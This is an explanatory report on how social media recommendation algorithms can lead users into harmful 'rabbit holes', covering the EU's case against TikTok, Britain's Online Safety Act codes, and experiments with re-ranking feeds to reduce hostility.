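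Officials called the accusation against TikTok the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They argued that a video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but hundreds in a row can hurt a vulnerable viewer.

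TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to prevent a series of similar videos on certain sensitive themes. This downstream filter acts on sequences, so it can limit repetition while leaving each video in circulation. The Commission judged it ineffective, and found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

TikTok's evidence doesn't settle whether dispersion works. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's 2025 risk report, which rates a broad group of risks, including repeated exposure, as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The report does not specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola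 points out, dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removals can't show whether it works.

TikTok may have much better evidence than any outside test can provide. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes designed to prevent repeated exposure. If TikTok assigned people to that group at random, it could measure the effect of the changes. Withholding a safety measure is also an obvious ethical problem. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, though his case alone can't show whether the changes would have protected him.

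The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to find. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

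Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened the investigation in February 2024, and the November preliminary findings were its fifth set against TikTok. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the company has faced no far-reaching consequences. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that TikTok made binding commitments in December 2025 to settle the part of the case about advertising. Other findings concerned researchers' access to data and, in July 2026, the safety of minors' accounts.

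In February 2026 the Commission had also objected to TikTok's addictive design. It asked the company to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendation system, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok called those findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

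The Commission has been separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram since May 2024. Its preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025 concerned other duties, including researchers' access to data and the tools for reporting illegal posts. In November 2026 officials acknowledged that other platforms also lead users into rabbit holes, but declined to discuss any company except TikTok.

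### Children's feeds in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 deals with filtering more directly. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act, and its codes for protecting children took effect in July 2025. Under the codes, a service with a recommendation system and a medium or high risk of harmful content should filter that content out of children's feeds. The rules are strictest for pornography and for material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A service may instead give low prominence to a second category of material, which includes abuse and incitement to hatred based on characteristics such as race or religion.

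This approach requires a platform to identify both the children and the harmful posts, and an error in either step can let harmful posts reach children. If age checks recognise 90% of children and the filter catches 80% of hateful videos, the platform blocks 72% of the hateful videos it would otherwise have recommended to children. The platform also has to update the filter as users adopt new codes. CAM and Futurism both found posts that used a juice emoji to refer to Jews, and Meta told Futurism it was improving its detection of coded antisemitic language.

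Adults have much less protection from content that is harmful but legal. Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined this gap after the riots of summer 2024, when false claims spread widely online about the identity of a 17-year-old who had murdered three girls in Southport. ISD's *Recommender Systems and Algorithms* lists the institute's written evidence to the inquiry, which covered the role of algorithms in the riots.

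The committee concluded in July 2025 that the Act, even if fully in force, would have made little difference to the spread of misleading posts during the riots. It recommended that platforms demote material that fact-checkers have identified as misleading and that could cause significant harm. This would extend filtering to adults' feeds, but platforms would demote a post only after someone had checked its claim, and the false story about Southport spread within hours.

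### Better filters or a different design

Ofcom's codes mainly require better filters, whereas the Commission, in its case against TikTok, wants the company to change the app's design. The advantage of the Commission's approach is that nobody has to identify every harmful video first. If a feed ignored viewing time, someone who stared at a hateful video in shock would not get more of them as a result. The case concerns mental health, but such a change could also affect how TikTok recommends extremist videos.

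A feed based on explicit preferences would help less with people who like and follow extremists, because they have chosen extremist videos. The flat-earth accounts in Pecher's audit liked and bookmarked every video that agreed with them, so such a feed might have treated these accounts much as the actual feed did.

Limiting repetition has a different weakness, because hateful content can span several topics. Harrison Dupré's feed branched out from antisemitism into racial pseudoscience, misogyny and conspiracy theories about Muslims. A dispersion rule that counted these as separate topics would treat the feed as varied. To recognise them as related, TikTok or Instagram would need a classifier for hateful content, which would need labels and retuning like any other filter.

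Dittmer argues for binding rules on design instead of quick fixes. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, goes some way towards this. It would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. But a platform might comply by adding another signal, such as the predictions of viewers' survey answers that YouTube already uses, and giving it very little weight.

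## Changing the ranking objective instead of filtering

If ranking stopped favouring harmful posts, filters would have fewer of them to catch. A rule against ranking by engagement alone doesn't specify what platforms should add to the formula or how much weight to give it. Researchers have tested several additions, mostly to reduce political hostility.

### Two posts and two new terms

The usual score is a weighted sum of predicted actions. With a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, the soup recipe in the earlier example scored 0.20 and the post accusing doctors of poisoning children scored 0.54. Suppose the platform now adds two terms:

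score = P(like) + 10 × P(reply) + a × S − b × H

S is the user's predicted stated preference, meaning the probability of answering "yes" minus the probability of answering "no" when asked whether they want to see such posts. H is a classifier's hostility score from 0 to 1. The platform chooses the weights a and b.

| | Soup recipe | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement score | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Stated preference (S) | +0.4 | −0.3 |
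| Hostility (H) | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Score with a = 1, b = 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Score with a = 0, b = 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Either term puts the recipe first if its weight is large enough. With *a* at 0.3 and no hostility penalty, the accusation still ranks first, scoring 0.45 to the recipe's 0.32. The recipe moves ahead when *a* reaches about 0.49, but that figure depends on the other weights. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) notes that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If this example used 27 instead of 10, *a* would have to be three times as large to put the recipe first.

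The terms also differ in whom they protect. For a user who distrusts doctors and would probably welcome the accusation, S might be +0.6. The stated-preference formula then gives the post 1.14 and ranks it first again. The hostility penalty is the same for every user, but it doesn't lower the score of a conspiracy theory written in polite language.

### What users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what people said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. As a chronological baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets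 in random order.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Readers said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

People rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than chronological tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site longer, so it held their attention with political tweets they would rather not have seen.

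Epstein and colleagues compared the values of 715 American X users, such as caring or respect for tradition, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended not to, especially for Democrats. Likes and reposts also matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them poorly, probably because people often reply to object, so a ranking formula that rewards replies would count those objections as interest.

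The evidence about replies is thin, since they made up under 7% of the 961 recorded actions, or about 65. If the explanation is right, though, a platform could improve its ranking without surveying anyone. In the two-post example, the recipe ranks first if a reply counts for less than one and a half likes.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. For example, a Democrat would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans.

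The selection also contained fewer tweets from the other side, so ranking by stated preference may increase people's exposure to views they already hold. That is a serious drawback for preventing radicalisation, because someone who is coming to hate a group may be happy to see more posts attacking it.

A small change to how ties were broken avoided much of this problem. Many tweets were tied because people could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers ranked the less hostile tweets first instead of ordering ties at random, hostile tweets became much rarer and the share of agreeable ones did not rise. The pool of 20 tweets was too small to show what a platform could do with millions, and it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Nobody used the simulated feed, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

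### Reordering live feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw on X during the 2024 American election campaign. Their browser extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The model flagged posts that expressed at least four.

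The 1,256 people who completed the study used their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The first group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its control group. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), its members ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. People who saw more flagged posts became 2.5 degrees colder.

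Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment, so they can't say how long the change lasted.

The extension demoted hostile posts after X had ranked them, so in practice it was a filter. The experiment is good evidence of how a less hostile feed affects readers, but it doesn't show how X's ranking model would behave if engineers trained it to avoid hostility.

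Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same approach for longer and on more platforms. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the five methods to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept their normal feeds.

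| Method | What it did | Effect on dislike of the other party, relative to one's own |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
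| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Together, the methods reduced this dislike by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, though the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

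Stray and colleagues also asked about support for partisan violence, which is much closer to radicalisation than dislike of a party, and found no significant effect. But an average could hide a change in a few people, and the extension reordered posts and comments, not group suggestions. None of these experiments measured whether anybody joined an extremist group.

### The cost in engagement

Platforms have usually assumed that a calmer feed would lose them money. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly under the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes interventions.

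The two versions of Piccardi and colleagues' paper on their X experiment report different effects on engagement. The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent or likes. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version later published in *Science* found that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The 2024 figures for this group were also lower, with likes on 4.15% of posts against 4.96% in the control group.

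Hiding posts altogether seems to cost platforms more. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, which reduced the time people spent there and the number of advertisements they saw. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports that users partly offset this by spending more time on other platforms, such as Reddit. A company that acts alone may therefore lose business to its rivals. Participants' own posts also became less toxic, so a change across a whole platform could reduce toxicity by more than the experiment did.

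### Retraining YouTube from outside

Users can also try to shift their recommendations by changing the viewing history that a platform learns from. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon and colleagues proposed CenterTube, a tool that plays videos in the background while the user is away. It checks the political slant of the videos on the homepage, plays a left-wing, centrist or right-wing video, then checks the homepage again. The researchers trained it by trial and error to bring the average slant as close to zero as possible.

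They tested it on scripted accounts. After 100 background videos, the share of left-wing videos on left-leaning accounts' homepages fell from 51% to 37%, while right-wing videos rose from 17% to 27%. On right-leaning accounts, right-wing videos fell only from 45% to 42%. Centrist videos fell slightly more, from 32% to 28%, while left-wing videos rose from 24% to 29%.

That result shows a flaw in the target. A homepage with ten videos at −0.9 and ten at +0.9 has an average slant of zero, so the tool would count it as perfectly balanced even though every video is extreme. The researchers note that other targets are possible, but a target for conspiracy theories would need a classifier to recognise them. Committed followers of extremist channels also have little reason to install such a tool.

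### Whether the retuning ends

A stated-preference term could need less upkeep than a text filter. A model can learn to predict survey answers from what similar people liked, so a group that changes its name or adopts code words would keep roughly the same score. But this is collaborative filtering again, and it would find the health group members most likely to welcome the conspiracy group. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to predict.

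A hostility penalty requires most of the same work as a filter, including labelling examples and keeping up with new code words. Choosing its weight takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a filter's threshold. In the two-post example, the accusation ranks higher when b is 0.4 and the recipe ranks higher when b is 0.5. X changed its weight on "not interested" repeatedly in 2026.

People who want attention will also adapt to any new formula. Uprank Bridging rewarded compassion and personal stories. A mother's gentle account of how she believes a vaccine injured her child has both, and could lead readers to an anti-vaccine group more effectively than an insult would. The experiments could not detect this kind of gaming because only a few thousand people used the browser extension, so authors had no reason to change what they wrote. Stray and colleagues expect authors to become more constructive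 if a whole platform adopts such a ranking. Some probably would, but recruiters might only change their tone.

A redesign tested on Bluesky reduces the reach of the small number of accounts that engagement ranking usually over-promotes, without moderating controversial posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) reports that people saw less contentious material and still had a positive experience. A movement could get around the redesign by spreading its posts across many ordinary-looking accounts.

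A platform could rank group suggestions by raw probability instead of lift. This would put the cooking group ahead of the conspiracy group without a classifier to measure hostility, but the suggestions would be blander. None of the experiments described here tried this ranking.

### Chronological feeds and no suggestions

A chronological feed orders posts by time rather than by predicted actions, so it has no objective to retune. If it shows only posts from accounts the user follows, it also can't recommend posts from strangers. In the studies by Milli and colleagues and on Bluesky, chronological feeds contained less hostile content than engagement-ranked ones.

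In the earlier experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, switching people to a chronological feed had no clear effect on their political attitudes. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that changing the mix of political views often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. Piccardi and his co-authors consider chronological ranking a blunt instrument, according to Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025). It works especially badly for people who already follow extremists, because it shows them everything those accounts post.

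Stopping recommendations for whole sensitive categories, as Facebook tried to do with politics and health, still requires a classifier for each category. It also makes it harder for harmless groups, such as those for surgery patients, to find members.

A platform could instead recommend only groups that reviewers have approved. At ten minutes each, checking 10,000 groups would take about 1,700 hours, and a new conspiracy group would not be recommended until someone had reviewed it. Small and new groups of every kind would be at a disadvantage, and reviewers would have to recheck approved groups in case they changed.

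Removing group suggestions altogether would need neither classifiers nor reviewers, though people could still find extremist groups through searches, links and invitations.
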